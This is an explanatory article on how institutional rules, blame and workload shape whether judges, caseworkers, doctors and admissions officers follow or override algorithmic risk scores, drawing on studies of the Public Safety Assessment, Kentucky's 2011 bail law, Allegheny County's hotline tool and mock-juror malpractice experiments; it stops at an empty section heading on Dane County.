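# How institutions shape whether people ignore or follow algorithmic risk scores

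## What is a risk score, and how can we tell whether it was ignored or followed?

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely an outcome is in one case, such as a defendant missing a court date or a borrower defaulting. Courts, hospitals, public agencies and firms compute these scores from recorded facts about a person and often leave the decision to a member of staff. Researchers say there is a "human in the loop" when a person makes or approves each decision that an algorithm informs. Some of these people decide as though they had never seen the score, and others follow it almost every time. The quality of the score may explain part of the difference. The difference also depends on the institution's rules for departing from a score, who takes the blame when a case goes wrong, how many cases a person must handle in a day, and whether colleagues discuss the case first.

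The formulas are mostly simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools and judges, finds that most criminal-justice instruments in use rely on older statistical methods, with little machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which informs decisions about people awaiting trial, is typical. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) reports that hundreds of localities in at least 26 American states use it. Its scoring rules are public and short enough to work through on paper.

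### From a defendant's record to a decision

This example applies the real rules of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to an invented man of 24 whom police have arrested for drug possession. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts use the tool, lists nine factors and the three outcomes that the PSA estimates: failure to appear in court, a new arrest before trial, and a new arrest for violence. A staff member checks the man's record and finds another charge still pending, one misdemeanour conviction, and one missed court date in the past two years. He has no felony or violent conviction and has never been sentenced to jail. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) allows staff to use only administrative records, not anything he tells an interviewer, so his job, housing and reason for missing court do not affect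 the score.

On the tables in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the pending charge adds three points towards his new-arrest score, and the conviction and the missed date add one each. Five or six points convert to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. His failure-to-appear score, which weights the same facts differently, is also 4. He has two points on the violence scale, and four are required for the violence flag. APPR (2022) prohibits scoring by hand, so software must do the calculations. It also requires courts to report the three results separately, alongside the person's result on each factor.

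If he had been 22, his age would have added two points, bringing his total to seven, which converts to a score of 5. The manual uses age at arrest rather than age at the alleged offence, so a birthday between the two can move a person down a category.

A score becomes a recommendation when an institution attaches an action to a range of scores. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the PSA does not by itself direct a judge to release or detain anyone. Each county draws up a grid that matches pairs of scores with a presumptive level of release. A leaflet from APPR on Fresno County's website, for example, pairs a failure-to-appear score of 1 and a new-arrest score of 2 with release on recognizance (a promise to return), and scores of 5 and 6 with supervision by pretrial services. Suppose our man's county attaches release with a monthly check-in to scores of 4 and 4.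 The judge hears the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, considers the charge, his work and his housing, and decides. If she orders release with the check-in, her decision matches the recommendation. If she demands cash bail instead, she overrides it.

Some departures from a score start with local policy rather than the judge. A person with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, so many jurisdictions tell judges to consider a higher release level in such cases whatever the score, APPR notes. Its guide also advises keeping these exceptions few so that they don't become the norm.

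### What makes a score good

Risk scores can be judged on calibration and on AUC, or area under the curve, and a score can do well on one but not the other. A score is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens. For example, among people with an estimated 10% risk of arrest, about 10% are arrested. The AUC measures how well the score ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was arrested before trial had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Halving every estimate of a well-calibrated score would make the estimates too low but leave the AUC the same, because the ranking would not change. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. They add that very few validation studies report calibration.

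Zottola and colleagues checked the PSA against 4,570 cases from Pennington County between 2018 and 2021. The share of people who stayed free of arrest fell from 86.4% at a new-arrest score of 1 to 60.6% at a score of 4 and 50.3% at a score of 6. People with higher scores were arrested more often, but by the field's benchmarks the score was only "fair" at ranking people by risk (an AUC between 0.55 and 0.63). The man in our example, who scored 4, would more likely than not have stayed free of arrest, and a man who scored 6 would have been slightly more likely to stay free than to be arrested.

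The failure-to-appear score did worse. People with a score of 1 made all their court dates in 67.1% of cases, compared with 58.6% for people with a score of 6. In the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA, a score of 1 corresponded to a success rate of about 90%. APPR warns that a county cannot know its own rate until it has used the tool for a while. Among Native American defendants in Pennington County, the order was reversed, and 43.3% of those with a score of 1 appeared, compared with 59.7% of those with a score of 6. Bad record-keeping may explain some of this, since the county's system could log a missed court date or an arrest for a case, but not both.

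Even a perfectly calibrated score does not determine where to draw the line between "low" and "high". A lower threshold flags more people who would have done nothing wrong, while a higher one misses more people who will do something wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard this choice as a value judgement that data cannot settle. A judge who departs from a recommendation may fully accept the estimate but disagree with the threshold.

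### Following, ignoring and relying well

If a score puts a person's chance of arrest at 40%, neither an arrest nor a clean record shows that the estimate was wrong. In the table, a score is therefore "right" if the action attached to it is the best one for the case, and "wrong" otherwise.

| | Decision follows the score | Decision departs from the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Score right for this case** | Appropriate reliance | Mistaken override |
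| **Score wrong for this case** | Mistaken agreement | Appropriate reliance, by a justified override |

Deference means following a score without weighing whether it is right for the case, and disregard means deciding as if one had never seen it. Both describe how a person reaches a decision, so neither corresponds to a single cell. A judge who always defers is right exactly when the score is right. The decisions of a judge who disregards the score can fall in any of the four cells, and will often agree with the score by coincidence.

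Psychologists call the habitual forms of these two mistakes automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it fails to flag. Much of the research on it concerns pilots in highly automated cockpits, who relied on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. Algorithm aversion, a term from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, is the tendency to discount an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than people. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that researchers found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where someone could in principle find the correct answer, while studies of algorithm aversion mostly used forecasts, where some error is unavoidable. Many risk scores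 are forecasts, so the person using one can seldom check it on the spot.

Because of a software fault, real decisions from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can nearly fill in the table. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time after the tool's launch in August 2016, the system miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores. The system also flagged the highest-risk cases, which workers could close without an investigation only if a supervisor approved. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but 57% of those flagged by mistake. The fault also made some scores too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others.

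The workers caught some of the errors, probably because they could still hear the call and open the underlying records, but they followed the mistaken flag more often than not. It is unclear how many of those decisions were "mistaken agreement", because "wrong" here means only that the displayed score differed from the one the model should have produced, and a call with a modest correct score can still describe a child in danger.

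### Why adherence is not influence

The adherence rate is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. An agency can compute it from its own files. Influence is the change in decisions caused by showing the score. An agency can't compute this from its files alone, because they don't record what people would have decided in the same cases without the score.

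Suppose a tool recommends release in 800 cases. Judges who see the recommendation release 600 of these people, an adherence rate of 75%. Without it they would have released 580, so showing the recommendation led to 20 more releases overall, or 2.5% of the 800 cases. Different numbers of changed decisions could produce that same net increase. The judges could have released 20 people whom they would otherwise have detained, or they could have released 100 such people and, out of distrust of the tool, detained 80 whom they would otherwise have released.

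*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) gives a model that separates adherence from responsiveness. Each judge has a default decision, the one she would make unaided. When the recommendation differs from her default, she switches to it with some probability, called her responsiveness. Adherence is the share of cases in which the default already matched the recommendation, plus responsiveness multiplied by the share in which it did not. In the example, the default was detention in 220 cases. If judges only move towards a recommendation, they switched in 20 of those 220, so responsiveness was about 9% even though adherence was 75%.

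Real figures show the same gap. After the Allegheny tool was introduced, workers investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for the flag, up from 58% before. The 13-point rise is a better guide to the tool's influence than the 71%, although other changes at the time could also have contributed to it. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no change in policy or in the calls coming in. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the court followed the PSA about 70% of the time, but its error rates did not change significantly.

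### The missing-outcome problem

If a judge overrides a high score and releases someone, researchers can see whether that person is later arrested. They can't test an override that detains someone with a low score in the same way, because nobody observes what that person would have done if released. In their study of Pennington County, Zottola and colleagues started with 20,326 cases and could analyse only 4,570. Over half of the excluded cases were still open. The researchers also had to exclude 118 people whom the court held without bail, and 2,956 for whom it set bail, since the files did not show which of these had paid and been released. Their results therefore describe only people whom the county released on a promise to return.

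A detained person with a score of 4 may not carry the same risk as a released person with a score of 4, because the judge may have seen something that the formula did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo. If such things help predict risk, the people a judge detains are riskier than released people with the same scores, and we can't fill the gap by assuming equal risk. A sentencing judge may also care about deterrence or a just punishment as well as risk, in which case an override isn't evidence that she thought the estimate was wrong.

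When courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, researchers can estimate the risk of some defendants whom stricter judges detain. Suppose two judges each receive 100 comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and police later arrest 18 of them. The strict judge releases 70, and police later arrest 12. If the lenient judge releases everyone whom the strict judge would, the additional 20 people account for six arrests. That gives an estimated risk of 30% for people whom the strict judge would detain and the lenient judge would release. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency like this in a 2018 study of bail decisions.

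For the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained, this method can only set bounds on the number of arrests that would follow release. Releasing all 100 people would lead to 18 arrests if none of the ten were later arrested, and 28 if all of them were. Kleinberg and colleagues ran simulations under several assumptions about this group to check whether their conclusions held. Bounds can be too wide to be useful, and researchers usually narrow them by making an assumption about what the judges saw.

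Researchers can also compare people just above and just below a cut-off. On the PSA's new-arrest scale, for example, six points convert to a 4 and seven to a 5. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a jump in detention at the cut-off is the effect of the category, and any difference in later arrests is the effect of the decisions it led to. This method, called regression discontinuity, works best for tools with a fine-grained underlying score. On the PSA, a single point can represent an actual missed court date, so people one point apart are less alike. The method also can't measure effects on people far from the cut-off.

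The most direct way to test whether a risk score influences decisions is to show it in a randomly chosen set of cases and withhold it in the rest. Any systematic difference between the two sets of decisions is then due to the score. We still can't observe what the detained people in either group would have done if released, so the test can establish that the score changed decisions, but not that each change was for the better.

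### Two scores for the same applicant

Researchers can also test whether a score influences decisions without judging who was right. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) asked only whether a different score would change the decision on the same person. Showing some people a deliberately worse score would be unethical, so they built two models with nearly the same accuracy. Both estimated applicants' chances of admission to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions round, using the university's own past decisions. One model learned from a single earlier year and the other from two. Their AUCs were 0.87 and 0.88 on held-out applicants from the previous year, but they put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen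 at random.

Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect did not grow steadily with the size of the disagreement, but switched between positive and negative. Yet admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score. To anyone with only the university's files, it would have looked as if officers were following the score, even though replacing it with another model's score made no detectable difference to admissions.

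The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of that size would still raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. Every application carried a score, so the experiment cannot show what officers would have done without one. Lee and colleagues add that they cannot tell whether officers gave the score little weight or gave it real weight but ignored modest differences. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus their attention, and did not attach an action to any range of scores. Officers might well respond differently to a score that came with a recommendation.

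### How a trial can change the judge

Randomised display assumes that showing the score in one case does not affect the decision in another. Raji and Liu argue that this will often be false when the decision-makers are human. A judge who sees a score in every second case may stick to her usual method throughout to be consistent, though she might come to use the score if she saw one every time. How much she responds to the score would then depend on the design of the trial.

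In the simplest version of the model, responsiveness is a baseline plus an amount that grows with the share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a score. Suppose the baseline is 10%, constant exposure would add 40 percentage points, and following every recommendation would raise the release rate by 20 points. In a trial that shows each judge the score in half her cases, responsiveness settles at 30%, and the measured effect is 30% of 20, or six points. If a court then adopts the tool for every case, responsiveness rises to 50% and the effect to ten points, so the trial understated the policy's effect by two-fifths even though it was properly randomised.

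A trial can also overstate the effect of full adoption. If judges heed "high risk" flags less as they see more of them, a trial that shows judges half the scores also shows them half the flags, so they heed each flag more than they would under full adoption. Judges might also lose trust in the tool as they see it make mistakes, but that requires prompt feedback, which courts rarely get.

So far this is all theory and simulation, and nobody has shown that real judges behave this way. When Raji and Liu reran the Dane County data with simulated judges who behaved as the model assumes, changing how often each judge saw scores shifted the estimated effect by up to tenfold for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. The Dane County researchers tested whether one case influenced the next and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffled the order of cases but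 kept the overall share with a score the same, so it could not have detected an effect of that share. The admissions experiment doesn't have this problem, because its officers saw a score on every file.

They suggest randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see the score and others never see it or see it only sometimes. The Dane County trial had only one judge, and this design needs a good number of them, because with two or three, ordinary differences in leniency would obscure the effect of the score.

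## How do blame, effort and authority affect reliance on a score?

A judge may face bad headlines or lose an election if police rearrest a defendant she released, but nobody can show that a defendant she detained would have stayed out of trouble. This gives her a reason to follow or reject a recommendation that doesn't depend on whether she believes the score.

### A judge's cut-off

Let p be the judge's own estimate, based on everything she knows, of the chance that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if she releases him. Let C be the harm to her personally if she releases him and he does either, and let D be the harm to her from detaining him, such as complaints about a full jail or her own discomfort at locking up an unconvicted man. Her expected harm from releasing him is pC, so she releases him when pC is less than D, or equivalently when p is less than D/C. If C is 10 and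 D is 2, she releases him when p is below 0.20.

Now suppose the county attaches recommendations to the scores. If it recommends release and the release goes badly, the judge can point to the recommendation, and we'll assume this cuts C by 40%. The county might also require the judge to give written reasons for detaining someone when it recommended release, which adds 0.5 to D. A recommendation to detain makes a bad release look reckless, and we'll assume it raises C by half.

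| Arrangement | C | D | Judge releases when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Release recommended | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Release recommended, and detaining requires written reasons | 6 | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| Detention recommended | 15 | 2 | 0.13 |

The hypothetical 24-year-old had a new-arrest score of 4, and in Pennington County about 39% of released people with that score were arrested again. If the judge takes 0.39 as her estimate of his chance of rearrest, she detains him whether there is no recommendation or the county recommends release. She releases him only if the county recommends release and she would have to write reasons for detaining him. Her estimate is the same in all three cases. These effects don't depend on the score adding information. A recommendation chosen by coin toss would influence her just as much if the public accepted it as an excuse.

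A recommendation changes only the decisions that fall between the old cut-off and the new one. If few defendants are in that range, adherence can be high even though the recommendation has almost no influence. Institutions can discourage departures from a recommendation by requiring written reasons for them or, as one insurer did, by setting adherence targets for staff.

### Does a moved cut-off make decisions worse?

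That depends on whether the original cut-off was in the right place. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) assumes in its main model that it was, meaning that an unaided judge weighs the two kinds of error as the institution would wish. The judge and the algorithm each have information that the other lacks. The judge sees a recommendation and then decides, and she incurs an extra personal penalty if she departs from it and is wrong.

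In their version, detaining someone counts as a loss only if he would have behaved well. If a needless detention is a loss of 2 and a bad release is a loss of 8, the judge releases when 8p is less than 2(1 − p), so the cut-off is again 0.20. If a bad release carries an extra penalty of 5 when the recommendation was to detain, the cut-off for those cases falls to 2/15, or 0.13, as in the table.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty never reduces adherence and never improves decisions from the institution's point of view. The judge stops acting on information that only she has. Suppose the score puts a man's risk at 0.25 and the county recommends detention. In court, the judge learns that he has moved in with his parents and found work, so she lowers her estimate to 0.15. Both she and the institution would want a man with that risk released, but she detains him because her cut-off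 for detention is 0.13. McLaughlin and Spiess also show that in some settings this loss is so large that any recommendation is worse than none.

The loss can also be small. In their main illustration, the judge and the algorithm each see an independent number between 0 and 1, and the defendant misbehaves if the two add up to at least 1. With the costs above, a judge deciding alone loses an average of 0.80 per case. A simple release-or-detain recommendation reduces this to 0.40 if departures carry no penalty. The penalty of 5 raises it only to about 0.41, and even an unlimited penalty raises it only to 0.45. But in this example the algorithm has as much information as the judge, and their combined information fully determines whether the defendant misbehaves. The penalty matters more when the outcome is hard to predict even with both sets of information.

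*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) assumes instead that a judge deciding without an algorithm is penalized only for mistakes the public can see. Those are lenient decisions after which the defendant misbehaves, so she has a reason to be harsh. The law asks for the lowest bail that will secure attendance at court and public safety, and a judge with these incentives may well be harsher than that. Suppose she should be harsh only with defendants whose risk is above 0.33, but fear of blame has lowered her cut-off to 0.20. A release recommendation that shields her from blame would then correct her decisions, although the same shift would be a distortion under McLaughlin and Spiess's assumptions.

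Albright contrasts this account with the view that recommendations matter only because they convey predictions. Kentucky judges could already see risk levels before the state attached recommendations to them, yet the recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the blame account better. Albright also gives anecdotes of officials deflecting blame and receiving it. Judges in New York City told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a person with low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

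### When is the file worth reading?

Blame also affects how closely a judge examines a case. Suppose she estimates a defendant's risk at 0.30 from a short summary. Reading the whole file would move her estimate to either 0.10 or 0.50, with equal probability, and the time spent reading would count as a loss of 0.3 to her.

Without a recommendation, she would detain him if she read only the summary, with a loss of 2. If she reads the file, half the time she will release him, with an expected loss of 1, and half the time she will detain him, with a loss of 2. Reading the file is worth the time because it lowers her average loss by 0.5, to 1.5.

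If the judge receives a release recommendation and must give written reasons for detention, releasing the man on the summary alone carries a loss of 1.8. Reading the file would lower the loss to 1.55, but that reduction of 0.25 doesn't justify the time, so she releases him without reading it. If the recommendation is to detain, reading would also lower her loss by 0.25, and she detains him without reading it. She defers in both cases, making opposite decisions about the same man without weighing the score. The release recommendation alone would not have stopped her from reading, since the file would still have lowered her loss by 0.5. The requirement for written reasons stopped her, though a county might well have introduced it to make judges think harder. A heavier caseload can have the same effect by making each hour more valuable.

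### Who should have the last word?

An institution can also choose whether the person or the algorithm decides. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts an earlier economic model of authority within firms to study this choice. In one example, a hiring manager may notice things about an applicant that aren't on the CV, but she may also want to discriminate. The harder she works, the more likely she is to discover which option is best, but each extra bit of effort is more burdensome than the last. The AI discovers the best option with a fixed probability and without effort. Whichever lacks the final say can report what it has found to the other, and if neither has found anything, they take a neutral option worth nothing.

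The manager works harder when she has the final say. Her work matters in either arrangement when the AI has found nothing, but if she decides, it also lets her choose the option she prefers over the one the firm prefers. In both arrangements she works less as the AI improves, because the AI is more likely to find an acceptable option without her.

Suppose the manager's favourite option is worth 1 to her and gives the firm 80% of the value of the firm's own best option, which is worth 0.5 to her. Suppose also that the effort needed to discover the options with probability e lowers her payoff by e²/2. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time, she discovers the options 70% of the time when she has authority and 40% of the time when she doesn't. On average, the firm gets 74% of the value of its best option if she has authority and 73% if the AI does, so it should leave the decision with her. If the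 AI succeeds 90% of the time, the figures are 85% and 91%, so the AI should decide.

Without AI, this manager would put in full effort and the firm would get 0.80, more than it gets with the 60% AI under either arrangement. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may rationally choose a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one biased towards options its staff dislike, so that they keep putting in effort. McLaughlin and Spiess also find that withholding help can improve decisions. In their case, a judge who gets no recommendation can act on useful private information without a penalty, so they suggest giving none in borderline cases.

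Both results are theoretical. The case for a less reliable AI depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its quality, which Athey and colleagues do not measure. Courts seldom make a score binding, but a judge who expects heavy blame for departing from it is in much the same position as the manager without authority, because what she finds in the file will rarely change her decision.

### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

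The model assumes that people blame a decision-maker less for following advice and more for rejecting it. The best evidence comes from experiments on medical malpractice, where a jury may decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer described an ovarian cancer patient to a representative sample of American adults in March 2020. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. The 1,356 participants who passed the checks each read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

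Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table groups both sets of results by what the doctor did. Higher ratings mean less blame.

| Doctor's treatment | AI's advice | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
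| Standard dose | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard dose | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In 2020, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice was therefore rated slightly lower than one who gave the nonstandard dose on its advice. This counts against the common legal argument that malpractice law will discourage doctors from following unusual advice from an AI because it favours standard care.

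Tacconelli and colleagues regard their American results as a successful replication, and the four ratings fall in the same order. But agreeing with the AI raised ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure, and among Germans who rated the nonstandard dose, it made almost no difference. The researchers also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These physicians rated a doctor who accepted the AI's advice at about 6, whichever dose it recommended, and a doctor who rejected advice to use the standard dose at 5.31.

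Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in lawsuits against radiologists who had overlooked an abnormality. In a case about a brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when an AI had found it.

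If we treat these percentages as a rough measure of C, contradicting a correct AI raised the radiologist's blame by about a third, while agreeing with a mistaken one lowered it by only about a tenth. The 40% cut in the worked example looks large by comparison. But when jurors were also told how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan, only a third of them sided with the patient in the case where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, about 40% below the share with no AI. An institution can therefore change how much agreeing with an algorithm protects people from blame by publishing its error rates, without altering the algorithm.

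An institution can also change the order of work. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a March 2026 follow-up in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan only after the warning, compared with 53% if he had also read it beforehand. The extra reading takes effort but makes disagreeing with the AI less legally risky. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, describes the usual incentive: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that radiologists' resulting caution leads to anxiety and unnecessary tests for patients.

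These participants judged invented cases alone, without hearing rival experts or arguing with other jurors. In every case, harm had already occurred, whereas a doctor deciding whether to follow advice must consider how likely harm is. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident the AI is wrong may still reduce her legal risk by rejecting its advice.

A small earlier experiment by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, bears on whether the prospect of blame changes professional decisions. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, three of them with results from a fake AI that was wrong on 12 images. In one session they believed that the AI's results would be deleted, and in another that they would stay on the patient's file. For the eight healthy patients whom the AI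 wrongly flagged, the radiologists ordered needless follow-up scans in 51.4% of readings without AI, 80.5% when they expected the AI's results to be deleted and 86.0% when they expected them to be kept.

The record made a statistically significant difference, but only of about two readings out of 40, among five radiologists who faced no real legal risk. Most of the increase occurred even when they expected that the results would not be kept. Fear of leaving a record may add to reliance on AI, but it explained only a small part of that reliance in this experiment.

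### When following the score is no protection

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that people in automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In a 2019 article, she compared them to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. A "moral crumple zone" protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude to handle a confusing situation. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors.

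Elish argues that automation can spread control among designers, managers and machines while responsibility stays with the person closest to the accident. Bail judges are in a similar position if they have a few minutes per case and a score they can't check. The county chose the tool and the thresholds, but the judge signs the order. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected to be held responsible too. One said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Participants also worried about their legal position if they disagreed with the AI.

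If they are right, the table at the start of this section is too symmetrical. Following a release recommendation would leave C at 10, while releasing someone against a recommendation to detain would still raise it to 15. Recommendations could then make judges harsher but not more lenient, unless they also gave judges more to lose by detaining someone. The brain-bleed experiment gives some support to this, because it found a large penalty for disagreeing with the AI and a small reward for agreeing. It does not fully test Elish's claim, because jurors could blame only the radiologist, not the hospital or the company that built the AI.

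### What if the judge simply knows better?

The main objection to this model is that people may depart from a score for good reasons unrelated to blame. A judge may know something the formula leaves out, or the law may require her to consider something the formula does not measure. For instance, she might see that a defendant is too ill to travel, or decide that jailing a young child's only carer would be disproportionate.

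The model can represent both private knowledge, which changes p, and legal or moral aims, which change D. If the child raises D from 2 to 3, the cut-off moves from 0.20 to 0.30, nearly as far as it moved when the release recommendation cut her blame. But with suitable values of p, C and D, the model can account for any decision, so we can't tell from an override alone which of the three was responsible. A high adherence rate is just as ambiguous, since judges may follow the score because they are afraid or because they agree with it.

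Each explanation for why judges depart from a score implies a different pattern in their decisions. If blame matters, decisions should change when an institution changes who must answer for them, even though everyone has the same information as before. Albright looked for such a change in Kentucky. If judges override the score because they know more, their overrides should predict misconduct better than the score does, at least where researchers can observe the outcome. Overrides that serve other legal aims need not predict misconduct better, and counting them as errors because the defendant was never arrested would hold the judge to a standard the law did not set.

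## Why do judges often depart from risk scores?

A 2011 Kentucky law recommended that judges release most defendants without money bail, but judges still required money bail or ordered detention in more than half of those cases. The law did increase the number of lenient decisions for these defendants by about half. However, judges had previously been so much harsher than the law recommended that, even after this large change, they often departed from its recommendation.

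### Kentucky before and after June 2011

Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at a Kentucky jail, a pretrial officer phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and got a bail decision in a few minutes. The officer could also mention the defendant's risk level on the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, but judges did not hear the points behind it. The assessment was a checklist with a maximum of 24 points, given for things such as a pending case or a past failure to appear. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high.

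House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, kept this calculation and added a recommendation of "lenient bail" (release with no money required) for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. About 90% were low or moderate risk, but judges granted lenient bail in only 32% of all cases before the law. The legislature recommended leniency below 14 points, whereas a cutoff of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing.

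After the law, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose from 31% to about 46%, which implies that judges still overrode the recommendation in around 54% of cases. Overrides were most common near the cut-off. Among defendants with a risk score of 13, the highest moderate score, the share given lenient bail rose from 18% to 28%, so judges still departed from the recommendation in about seven cases out of ten. Among those with a score of zero, the share rose from 60% to 75%.

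Judges could depart from the recommendation with almost no effort. The law required them to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough. In the blame model, this requirement added very little to D, the harm to the judge from detaining someone.

### How much of the change came from the recommendation?

The 2011 law recommended leniency, but it also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored until then, and changed how police handled minor offences. Megan Stevenson's 2018 article, one of the first to study the law, measured the combined effect of these changes. Albright tried to separate the effect of the recommendation from the rest, and her method also shows how often judges used the risk level before the law required them to consider it.

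She compared defendants just below 14 points with defendants at 14. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. The recommendation didn't cause all of this gap, since judges also heard the word "moderate" for the first group and "high" for the second, and people with 14 points were more likely to have a felony conviction. But those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves an effect of 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Only 16% of people with 14 points got lenient bail, so this is an increase of about 40% over their rate.

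If some judges ignored the risk level before the law, the 6.2 points would include the effect of getting them to consider it. To correct for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. The difference across that boundary was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label had the same effect on every judge who considered it, judges were already considering it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9). Correcting for the other 20% lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to no less than 4.6 points, or about 30%.

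She also looked at people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Judges learn nothing new from a "low risk" label for such a person, but the share of this group given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. That is hard to explain if judges were only learning from the score. The short period before the law weakens all these estimates, because the checklist had changed in March 2011 and less than three months of cases were comparable.

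Two other studies that Albright cites are consistent with this. When American officials miscalculated the range in a sentencing guideline, sentences moved with the mistaken figure. When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release recommendations from its risk tool, its release rate fell by 50%, but the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

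### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges have more reasons to look beyond risk in sentencing than in bail decisions. In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing to identify low-risk people whom judges could divert from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in a 2024 study that judges often overrode the tool and that its influence shrank over the years.

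The defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the recommendation. Young, married and employed defendants tended to get lighter sentences. Some of these departures may reflect deliberate disagreement about the purpose of sentencing. Youth usually raises a risk score, as it does on the PSA, but a judge may see it as a reason for mercy, so being young can raise the score and still lead to a lighter sentence. A job or a spouse may also matter to a judge for reasons other than risk.

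Race is harder to defend as a reason for departing from a score. Black defendants received longer sentences than expected from the recommendation alone, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against an out-group may be the cause. The discretion that lets a judge consider a defendant's youth also lets her treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the tool. In the simulation, sentences were shorter and fewer people were in prison, but reoffending was slightly higher. The legislature had roughly this tradeoff in mind. However, the simulation assumed that people in prison were no riskier than released people with the same score. If they were riskier, the increase in reoffending would have been larger.

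### The randomised trial in Dane County

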